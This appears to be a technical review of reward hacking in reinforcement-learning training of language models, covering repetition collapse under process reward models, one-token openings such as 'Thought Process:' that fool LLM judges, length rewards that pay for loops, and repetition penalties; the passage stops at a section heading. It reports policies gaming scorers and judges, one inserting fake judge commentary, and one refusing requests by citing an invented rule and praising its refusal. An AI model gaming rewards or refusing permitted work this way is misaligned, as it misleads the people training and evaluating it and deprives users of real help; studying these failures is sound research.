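*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which long, repetitive responses began to count as correct answers. Within five updates, both the reward and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. The policy was solving mathematics problems, so the run doesn't directly show whether a judge would fail in the same way. Still, it is the closest published look at how rewarding repetition might make training collapse. The team also tried the obvious fix of withholding the reward from repetitive responses, but it barely helped.

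### Two sources of reward

The policy received reward from two sources. One was a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The other was a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. A process reward model can score solutions to problems without a known answer, but like any learned reward it may score some text too highly.

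Cheng and colleagues built their step scorer by replacing the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with one that outputs a score. They then trained the model on PRM800K, a public set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. This was slightly above the previous best of 56.5, so an unusually poor scorer doesn't explain what followed.

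The team trained its policies on about 8,000 problems. Each update used 512 responses, eight for each of 64 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The method, called PURE, calculates advantages with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its verifier reward gives it an advantage of +1, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. In the runs that combined rewards from the verifier and the step scorer, only 800 problems had a known answer, and the step scorer supplied the whole reward for the rest.

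### Adding up the step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. When each step is scored, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues give the credits for a real nine-step response, in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. The planning steps got credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solving step got negative credit. Training on such credits favours planning over solving, and the team saw responses that listed what one could do without ever working out an answer.

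PURE uses the lowest step score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. To approximate this, the team reweights each step score $r_i$ before summing:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The smaller $T$ is, the more the worst step dominates. In the nine-step example, which uses $T = 1$, all the credits become negative, and the largest penalty (-0.32) falls on the first wrong step. At $T = 0.1$, which the main runs use, the reweighted scores would add up to about -0.66, close to the worst step's score of -0.70.

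Repetition can raise a response's score when its step scores are summed. A sentence that restates the question contains no error, so a step scorer may well give it a positive score. If that score is 0.5, writing the sentence forty times adds 20 to the sum. If the response is instead given the minimum of its step scores, repetition can't raise its score, because adding steps never raises the minimum. Repetition doesn't lower the minimum either, as long as each copy scores at least as well as the worst step already there.

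Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw summed step scores lead to repetition. When they trained a Qwen mathematics model with two existing kinds of step scorer, the reward rose quickly, responses became very long, a measure of repetition came close to its maximum and accuracy fell. Reward hacking typically took this form in their experiments. Their own scorer avoided it, even though they summed its scores too. It rewards each step with $\log(1-h)$, where $h$ is the estimated probability that the solution goes wrong at that step. They attribute the improvement to the close link between these rewards and the final answer. A simpler reason may be that the logarithm is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total.

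The table compares the two ways of assigning credit in PURE, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the model averaged 39.5 before training. The second row comes from *Logs of PURE*, the team's published notes on its training runs.

| Credit | Problems with a known answer | What happened | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
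| Sum | None, or 800 | Collapse at step 25 | About 30 at step 80 |
| Sum | 8,000 | Stable training | 51.2 |
| Minimum | None | Reward hacking at step 270 | 49.3 (best checkpoint) |
| Minimum | 800 | Stable training | 53.3 (best checkpoint) |

Training on the summed scores did not collapse when the verifier could check every problem, but it failed almost at once when few or no answers were known. By step 300 of the failed run in the logs, the step scorer's reward had risen while the verifier's reward had dropped to almost zero.

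Taking the minimum delayed the failure and changed its form. At about step 270, the verifier's reward fell sharply while the step scorer's kept rising. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows, and it gave these remarks high scores as if a solution were still to come. Taking the minimum probably also encouraged such short responses, because a one-step response has only one chance of a low score and every further step adds another, whereas summing favours more steps.

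Another version of the advantage formula penalised responses with many steps. The scorer splits responses into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put everything into a single step.

Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's training stable. "Thank you." never matches a known answer, so the verifier gives it no reward. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The mixed run beat the verifier-only run by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Adding more known answers didn't raise the average further. It was 50.9 with all 8,000 answers and 48.3 with only 80.

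Step 270 isn't a general figure for when collapse occurs, either. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reused PURE's code and minimum rule with their own scorers. The same mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 steps with a scorer trained on human labels, but finished training with no sign of reward hacking when the scorer was trained without any labels. When they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead, the policy hacked both scorers before training ended, and adding true answers for 10% of the data didn't reliably prevent this.

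### What happened between steps 360 and 380

Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues trained it with both sources of reward and the minimum rule, but doubled the process rewards. They plotted response length, repetition and truncation separately for responses the verifier marked correct and incorrect.

Up to step 360, training was stable. Incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and no correct response was highly repetitive or hit the length limit. This stability is expected from how advantages are calculated, because a repetitive response that ends in a wrong answer receives no reward from the verifier.

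At step 361, some repetitive answers were marked correct. Cheng and colleagues call these pseudo-positive samples. At step 365, rewards and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply. Length, truncation and repetition kept rising in both groups until step 380. The team made one gradient update per training step, so the policy went from the first visible pseudo-positives to collapse in five updates.

A response that hits the length limit can be marked correct only if the verifier finds the answer before the cut, so the policy presumably solved the problem, stated the answer and then kept writing. A judge whose verdict comes last is partly protected from this, unless the program that extracts verdicts accepts one from the middle of the text.

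Clipping and the KL penalty did little to restrain the policy in this run. With a single update per batch, each token's probability is unchanged since sampling, so clipping doesn't apply. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001. Under the probabilities assumed earlier, the policy would differ from the reference model by about 76 nats in total over a loop of 8,000 tokens, giving a penalty of less than 0.08, compared with a reward of 1 from the verifier alone. The low learning rate was the only real limit on how far each update could move the policy.

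Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pseudo-positive samples caused the collapse. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If something else was already pushing the policy towards loops, some looping responses would eventually contain a correct answer, and the pseudo-positives would be an early symptom of the collapse.

There is some reason to suspect the step scorer, the other source of reward. It rewarded all 512 responses in an average batch, at double weight. The verifier could reward only about 51 of them, or some 250 over the five updates, because only a tenth of the problems had known answers. According to Cheng and colleagues, the step scorer could have detected repetition but failed because its training data contained no repetitive patterns.

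The team analysed only this one collapsed run in such detail, and all its policies came from the Qwen2.5 family. It is unclear whether the collapse would have happened without the doubling. The published curves don't include policy entropy, so they don't show whether entropy exploded before the collapse, after it or not at all.

### The repetition score and the failed repair

Cheng and colleagues used a score based on suffixes to find repetitive responses automatically. A suffix is the part of a text from some point to its end. If a text repeats itself, two of its suffixes will begin with the same long stretch, and the score measures how long these shared beginnings are. The team counted a response as highly repetitive if its score was above 0.2.

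A public script by yuccaaa, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculates a score of this kind, though it may differ in detail from the one in PURE. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically, counts how many characters each shares with the next, and divides the total by $n(n+1)/2$, where $n$ is the length of the text. The string "abcabc" has six suffixes, which sort as follows:

abc, abcabc, bc, bcabc, c, cabc

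Neighbours share 3, 0, 2, 0 and 1 characters at the start, 6 in all. Dividing by 21 gives 0.29, which is above the threshold. Swapping the last two letters gives "abcacb", which still uses each of the three letters twice. But its neighbours share only 3 characters in all, so the score falls to 0.14 and the string passes.

Longer texts can contain more repetition and still pass. If a share $f$ of a response is one short phrase repeated exactly, and the rest doesn't repeat, the score is roughly $f^2$, so the loop has to fill about 45% of the response before the score reaches 0.2. A response made entirely of loops could also pass if it switched to a new phrase after every tenth of its length, because each loop would add about 0.01, for a total of 0.10. A penalty on repeated word sequences would catch this, but it would miss a policy that repeats the same point in new words each time.

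Cheng and colleagues tried to fix this by using the score to give highly repetitive responses with correct answers a reward of 0 instead of 1. This didn't help much, and training still collapsed. They explain that the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the score doesn't detect, such as restating the same point with near-synonyms.

This could have happened even with a filter that was hard to fool. The filter removed the reward for exact loops but not for loose ones, which gave loose loops an advantage over exact ones. If a policy already produces both kinds, training only has to make the loose ones more common.

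The repair may also have failed because it left the process reward in place. The description mentions only a change to the verifier's reward. In the nine-step example, good steps scored as high as 0.99. If the worst step of a repetitive solution scored 0.9, the doubled process reward would be 1.8, so removing the verifier's reward of 1 would leave most of the incentive. The 0.9 is an assumption, but the team could test this explanation by withholding both rewards from the flagged responses, which they don't report doing.

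A reward of 0 is also a weak deterrent, because it leads to a negative advantage from the verifier only if another response in the group succeeded.

### Rules about wording and rules about meaning

A filter for a judge's chain of thought would have the same gap. It could remove three thousand copies of "the", but a judge could restate one criticism in twenty different ways and keep its reward. Such a filter is still worth having against the crudest loops, but a low repetition score after training against it wouldn't show that the problem is gone, because the repetition may only have changed form.

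A badly designed reward rule can even create repetition. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effects of systematic verifier errors. In one experiment, correct answers earned a reward only if a language detector classified the response as something other than English. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, while an OLMo model earned the reward by adding repetitive English words that caused the detector to misclassify its responses as non-English.

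Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing the step scorer with one that writes out its reasoning before scoring, since such a model might recognise both endless repetition and an empty "Thank you." *ScalePRM* (2025) tested scorers that write out their judgments and found that policies could fool them too. Without strict rules on the format of answers, the policy attempted the given problem, failed, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. With two of the step-by-step scorers, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. With a scorer that judged only the outcome, training went smoothly until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

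*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* provides the most direct evidence about judges. It rewarded a judge for matching critiques written by people. At first the reward measured only how many of the human points the judge covered, and the judge produced far too many critiques. A second version of the reward also penalised points with no match. Late in a longer run, the judge began to write the same critique over and over. Its responses became excessively long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. A likely reason is that every copy of a valid point counted as another match.

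In that run, a reward did make a judge's reasoning repetitive, and its verdicts got worse as the repetition grew. The judge repeated whole arguments, and the description mentions neither a sudden collapse nor entropy. To fix the repetition, the team told the model that compares the critiques to check first whether the judge had made the same argument several times. This check can catch paraphrases that the suffix score would miss, but it relies on another language model, which the policy may also learn to fool.

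## A judge that paid for empty openings

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* grew out of a failed training run in which the policy stopped answering questions. The judge was a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose weights stayed fixed. It received the correct answer to each question and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched. The policy's reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

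The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. The policy made one pass through 30,000 problems and wrote four responses to each. During training, its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose steeply. The team then tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, the entire response was "Thought Process:". Almost all the others were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

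The policy's true accuracy must have collapsed, but its judged reward did not. The paper gives no entropy figures, but a rough estimate from its list of outputs puts the entropy of a whole response at about 0.3 nats, less than the 0.5 nats assumed earlier for a single token of ordinary text. By that estimate, the run ended in entropy collapse, though the estimate would be too low if the team sampled these outputs at a low temperature.

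### How a false positive takes over

The process starts by accident, because a policy that often begins its solutions with a heading will occasionally write the heading and stop. Such a response should earn nothing, but this judge usually accepted it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as how often the policy writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In a batch of 512 responses, a pattern that the policy writes once in 200 times and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards.

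As with repetition, empty openings spread only if they earn more reward on average than the other responses. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of the policy's real attempts and 90% of its empty openings. At first, an opening has an expected advantage of about +1.0. As openings take over, the average reward rises towards 0.9. Once nearly every response is an opening, a real attempt has an expected advantage of about -1.7, so training suppresses the responses that could help the policy recover. The 40% is an assumption, but the argument holds for any figure below 90%. An opening can also earn a reward on any question, so updates from different prompts all reinforce the same few tokens.

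Lyu and colleagues tested the role of exposure in controlled runs. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of 14 known empty or misleading patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they mixed the patterns into its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. On hard problems, a pattern spread rapidly in 12 of the 21 runs that started this way, and the first to spread was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and how often the policy used each pattern at the start would have identified it in 2. Three control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

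No pattern became common on easy problems. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of early responses on these problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones, so an accepted pattern stood out less from its group. When the team blocked the leading pattern by rule in two runs, a different pattern took over, only 10 and 20 steps later than the first one had.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar failure without planting any patterns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics and used a small judge to recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Fine-tuning had made this judge more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged. The reward as assessed by GPT-4o later fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single character or long,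 meaningless text. In a separate test, the judge accepted meaningless text on 10.6% of problems. Before fine-tuning, it had accepted such text on 20.8%, yet a policy trained against that version never exploited it. A judge's false-positive rate alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a run will fail.

### Short responses and long loops

The long meaningless text in that run is close to repetition, although Huang and colleagues don't describe it as repetitive. Empty openings look different on a training chart because they make responses shorter, as the "Thank you." responses did in the PURE runs, whereas loops push responses towards the length limit.

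The KL penalty was active in the collapsed run, with a coefficient of 0.01. Suppose the reference model would write the opening and stop there once in a million responses. The policy's total divergence is then about 14 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.14, small compared with a reward of 1. But those 14 nats are spread over only about four tokens, an average of 3.5 nats per token, whereas the average stayed below 0.01 in the 8,000-token loop considered earlier. The empty openings would therefore show up on a chart of KL divergence per token, while the loop could easily go unnoticed, even though the penalty prevents neither.

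Per-token averaging gives a short opening very little weight. In a group with seven 400-token responses, a five-token opening gets about 0.2% of the weight, instead of the 12.5% it would get if all eight responses counted equally. Lyu and colleagues used per-token averaging and empty patterns still took over, so it isn't much protection.

The reward curve can be misleading. In the PURE run with pseudo-positive samples, rewards and true accuracy fell together, but when a judge keeps accepting degenerate output, its reward can stay high or continue to rise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a gap between reward and quality in training on medical questions. Reward from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply, while scores from a reference panel improved much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy peaked at step 200 and had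 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the policy's HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

A fixed judge can also reward repetition. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored a policy's attempts to write like a person in conversation. The policy learned to write overlong replies and to repeat recent turns of the dialogue word for word. The team tried better filters and a reward based on length, but the policy found other exploits. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that the team didn't use for training.

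### Which judges accept empty responses

Many other judges had the same fault. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Four of the responses were blank or punctuation, and six were generic openings. The table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly accepted. The middle three columns cover GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the last column averages all ten responses and all five sets.

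| Judge | Single space | Colon | "Thought process:" | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 23.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| General-Verifier | 53.4 | 0.7 | 37.9 | 9.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 6.0 |

A judge with a low average error rate can still have a serious flaw, and one such flaw is enough for a policy to exploit. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of problems from a mathematics competition.

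Newer judges reject most of these responses. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of their 14 patterns, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. Rates can also vary for the same model. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B with their own instructions, problems and patterns, it accepted only 1.2% on average, compared with 66.8% in the table. To know its judge's rate, a team would have to measure it with the exact prompt and kind of question used in training.

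Larger judges weren't consistently safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The team suspects that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's response. Removing the question from the prompt gave this idea some support, as the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to 0. But its rate on general reasoning questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to recognise a good answer.

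### Training the judge on empty responses

To repair the fault, the team added examples of it to a judge's training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses labelled as right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. They made sure none of the ten test responses appeared among these examples. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples and named the judges Master-RMs.

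The smaller repaired judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and 2.9% in the worst combination of response and question set. The Qwen model accepted 12.6% on average before any training as a judge and 1.1% after training on the original 160,000 examples alone, so most of the average improvement came from ordinary training. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which was 11.5% without them. They barely changed agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers, which was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

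These tests used fixed responses, not a policy that could find new flaws during training. The added examples also contain openings but no loops, so a judge that rejects a lone opening might still accept a full page of repetition. A team worried about loops would presumably have to add repetitive responses labelled as wrong.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reported mixed results from asking a judge to reason before its verdict. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on questions from many subjects fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K, the same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

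In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave only a score, while others first wrote reasoning modelled on gpt-oss-120b's. The judges' scores then served as the reward for training policies to follow general instructions, a task with no reference answers.

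After fine-tuning, 5% to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated tokens or never stopped. Reinforcement learning with a reward of -1 for an invalid score cut this to below 1%. This is a small piece of evidence for the earlier argument that a verdict reward removes loops that never reach a verdict.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up hacking it. Most reached the top score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the problem. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

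gpt-oss-120b's scores for policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the team read the outputs of one high-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that it refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. In the printed example, it repeats these claims many times. This repetition may have raised its score, though the team didn't measure the effect separately.

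The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, so a second judge also missed the problem. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share some weaknesses as judges, and the small judges may have picked up others by training on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Yet judges without that training failed more visibly. Policies hacked both the judges that didn't reason and the reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, but then scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b.

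A judge's reasoning can also make its verdict worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. In 12 of 16 comparisons, policies did best when the verdict came first. With weaker judges, a mistaken critique may lead to a mistaken verdict.

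### Adding a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave the judge an opposing argument to read. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy solved a mathematics problem and then, with a different prompt, wrote a short critique of the solution. The judge, a weaker Gemini model, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The team used the true answers only to measure the results.

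Without the critic, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert fake commentary from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its responses contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge's flaws are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

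With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training on true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a team without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early experiments, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the verdict. The solver's reported exploits didn't include empty openings or loops. A critic should find it easy to point out that a response contains no answer or repeats itself, but the experiments didn't test this.

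## Length rewards that paid for repetition

Training can lengthen the policy's responses when the reward depends on length, whereas it shortens them when a judge accepts empty openings. The easiest way to lengthen a response is to repeat what it already contains.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The model had first learned from long solutions by a stronger model. When the only reward was 1 for a right answer, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training accuracy dropped to near zero. The team then designed a new reward to control response length.

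### The cosine reward

For a response of length $L$ and a limit of $L_{\max}$, the cosine reward is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{long}} + \frac{r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

It slides smoothly from $r_{\text{short}}$ for a very short response to $r_{\text{long}}$ for one just below the limit. For right answers, the main runs used values of 2 and 1, so a short solution earned more than a long one. For wrong answers the values were -10 and 0, so a long failure cost less than a short one. A response that hit the limit of 14,336 tokens got -10. The formula gives these rewards:

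| Response length (tokens) | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.99 | -9.88 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | -5.00 |
| 12,000 | 1.06 | -0.64 |
| 14,336 (cut off) | -10 | -10 |

The team wanted the model to think for longer when it was unlikely to be right. But the reward formula uses only the length and the correctness of the answer, so 10,000 tokens of filler get the same reward as 10,000 tokens of thought.

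Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $s$, and filler doesn't change $s$. Stretching a very short response almost to the limit gains 10 points if the answer is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. The expected change is

$$10(1-s) - s = 10 - 11s$$

Filler raises the expected reward by 10 on a problem the policy never solves and by 4.5 on one it solves half the time. It stops raising the reward only when the policy is right more than 91% of the time. The incentive to add filler is therefore strongest on unsolved problems, where real reasoning gets no more reward than filler because it doesn't lead to a right answer either.

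With enough training, the policy began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They observed more of this repetition when training accuracy was low, as the formula predicts. They describe it as reward hacking, not collapse, and don't report policy entropy. The run shows that a reward can make repetition more common in a policy that solves problems, but it doesn't show the later steps.

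No published judge seems to have trained with this reward, but the incentive to repeat would be worse for a judge. A judge that reasoned for 1,000 tokens and was right 70% of the time would average a reward of -1.57, while one that repeated itself for 12,000 tokens and then guessed would average +0.21. Repetition would earn the higher average reward if at least about 83% of the loops ended before the limit.

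### A penalty on repeated tokens

To stop the repetition, the team added an n-gram penalty. An n-gram is a run of $N$ consecutive tokens. The penalty gives each token $t$ its own reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } t \text{ lies in an n-gram that occurred earlier in the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $N = 3$ and each word counted as a token, the rule penalises each of the last four words in "the answer is B because the answer is B". The sixth to eighth words, "the answer is", and the seventh to ninth, "answer is B", both repeat earlier three-word sequences. The first five words get no penalty because they don't repeat anything.

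Yeo and colleagues used $N = 40$ and $P = -0.05$. With a window that long, the sentence above would not be penalised. Three thousand copies of "the" would receive a total of about -150, because every copy after the first would lose 0.05. The cosine reward gives a wrong answer at most about 0.0011 per extra token, so the penalty for an exact loop is some 46 times the reward for its length. Filler that never repeats 40 tokens exactly still goes unpenalised, and a policy can evade the filter by rewording, as one did in the PURE runs. This may be why Yeo and colleagues needed a stronger penalty when accuracy was low.

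The run with the penalty did better on mathematics and general reasoning tests than the run without it, and its responses were shorter.

### Why the position of the penalty matters

The team found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than giving the whole response one penalty. A whole-response penalty, such as the one in OmniVL-Guard, would give the sentence about the answer being B a single penalty of -0.29. GRPO would apply that penalty equally to all nine words, including the five that repeat nothing.

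PPO can be more precise because it gives each token its own advantage. It adds up the rewards from that token onwards and subtracts a second network's estimate of that sum. This second network is called the critic. A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, so a penalty $d$ tokens ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^d$. Yeo and colleagues changed PPO so that the repetition penalty could have its own discount factor.

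Suppose a response has 1,000 sound tokens followed by 2,000 repeated ones, and the penalties for repetition total -100. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the return at every sound token includes the full -100, as does the return at the token that starts the loop. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalties contribute about -5 to the return at the token that starts the loop and about -0.03 at a token 500 positions earlier. The critic could in principle cancel the -100 on the sound tokens, but only if it could predict the loop.

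In these tests, a mild discount on the penalty worked better than a strong one. Changing the penalty's $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.999 raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7% to 58.0% and improved two of the other three scores. At 0.99, the MATH-500 score was higher than with no discount, but the other three were lower. The paper gives no scores for a single whole-response penalty, so that comparison relies on the team's description. When the correctness reward was also discounted, with $\gamma$ at 0.99 for both rewards, the MATH-500 score fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% measured before reinforcement learning, probably because early steps towards a right answer got too little credit.

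### What happened without a penalty

The clearest collapse comes from a medical model. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, wanted short answers to easy questions and longer reasoning on hard ones. Two existing rewards for brevity had made both length and accuracy collapse in their tests. Their own system, AdaThink-Med, therefore also rewards length when the policy gets a hard question wrong. That part of the reward is

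$$\min\left(1,\ \rho\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is a running average of response length on hard questions. The factor $\rho$ runs from 0.5 for the most uncertain responses to 1 for the most confident. The result counts at half weight, alongside rewards for accuracy and format.

Two features of this formula favour repetitive loops. Because the average length $\bar{L}$ rises as responses get longer, a wrong answer has to keep growing to earn the same reward. The formula also gives the most confident response the maximum reward at twice the average length, while the least confident has to reach four times the average. Rui and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the most uncertain fifth of the tokens, so a loop that fills nearly the whole response would probably count as very confident.

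They trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the n-gram penalty from Yeo and colleagues. The scores are averages over six sets of medical questions.

| Llama-3.1-8B run | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length reward | 56.72% | 410 |
| AdaThink-Med without the repetition penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 |
| AdaThink-Med with the repetition penalty | 55.59% | 64 |

Without the penalty, the policy fell into n-gram loops and every response reached the length limit. Its accuracy of 13.26% is probably worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that most responses never reached an answer. This is the strongest evidence that a repetition penalty can prevent a collapse of true accuracy. However, Rui and colleagues report only this run's final figures, so they don't show when it failed, whether its training reward fell or how its entropy changed.

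Qwen2.5 models trained with the same length reward did not need the penalty. The team calls this difference unexplained. Llama may have produced more loops before training, giving the reward more to reinforce, but the paper doesn't report how often either model looped at that stage.

Rui and colleagues also tested the cosine reward and reported 38.10% accuracy at 974 tokens, close to the limit. This would fit the account above, but they reported identical scores for Llama and Qwen on every test, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

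### Charging more for early loops

In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models with a relative of GRPO and no KL penalty. They applied a repetition penalty to the whole response, equal to the share of it that lies inside a detected loop, from 0 to 1. An 8,000-token response that loops from token 2,000 to the end loses 0.75, while one that loops from token 7,200 loses 0.1. The published curves show that the 7-billion-parameter model trained more steadily with the penalty, but the text gives no figures for the difference.

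GRPO's scaling can cancel a penalty for repetition. Suppose a group of eight contains four ordinary right answers, three ordinary wrong ones and one right answer that loops for three quarters of its length. Without the penalty, the looping response gets an advantage of +0.77. With it, the response earns 0.25 instead of 1, its advantage becomes -0.59, and training discourages it. But if the looping response is the only right one and the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore fails on the hardest problems, where the only right answer in a group may well be a pseudo-positive sample. Dr. GRPO would help because it skips that scaling, so the penalty would lower the advantage from 0.875 to 0.22. A deduction larger than 1 would make the advantage negative.

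The evidence from medical advice is weaker. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support*, used GRPO to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to look up guidelines and recommend antibiotics and similar drugs. Training with their full reward, which included a repetition penalty weighted at a tenth of the main term, lasted all 3,500 planned steps. When they removed the penalty, the gradients became unstable at about step 3,300.

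Removing any of three other components brought instability sooner, at about steps 600, 1,700 and 2,200, so the penalty seems to have mattered least. Without the penalty, and with no guidelines to consult during the test, scores fell from 0.841 to 0.830 on hospital cases and from 0.627 to 0.583 on published case challenges, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so a failure that late could be chance. They also don't say whether the unstable run produced repetitive text.

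### When a filter removes good reasoning

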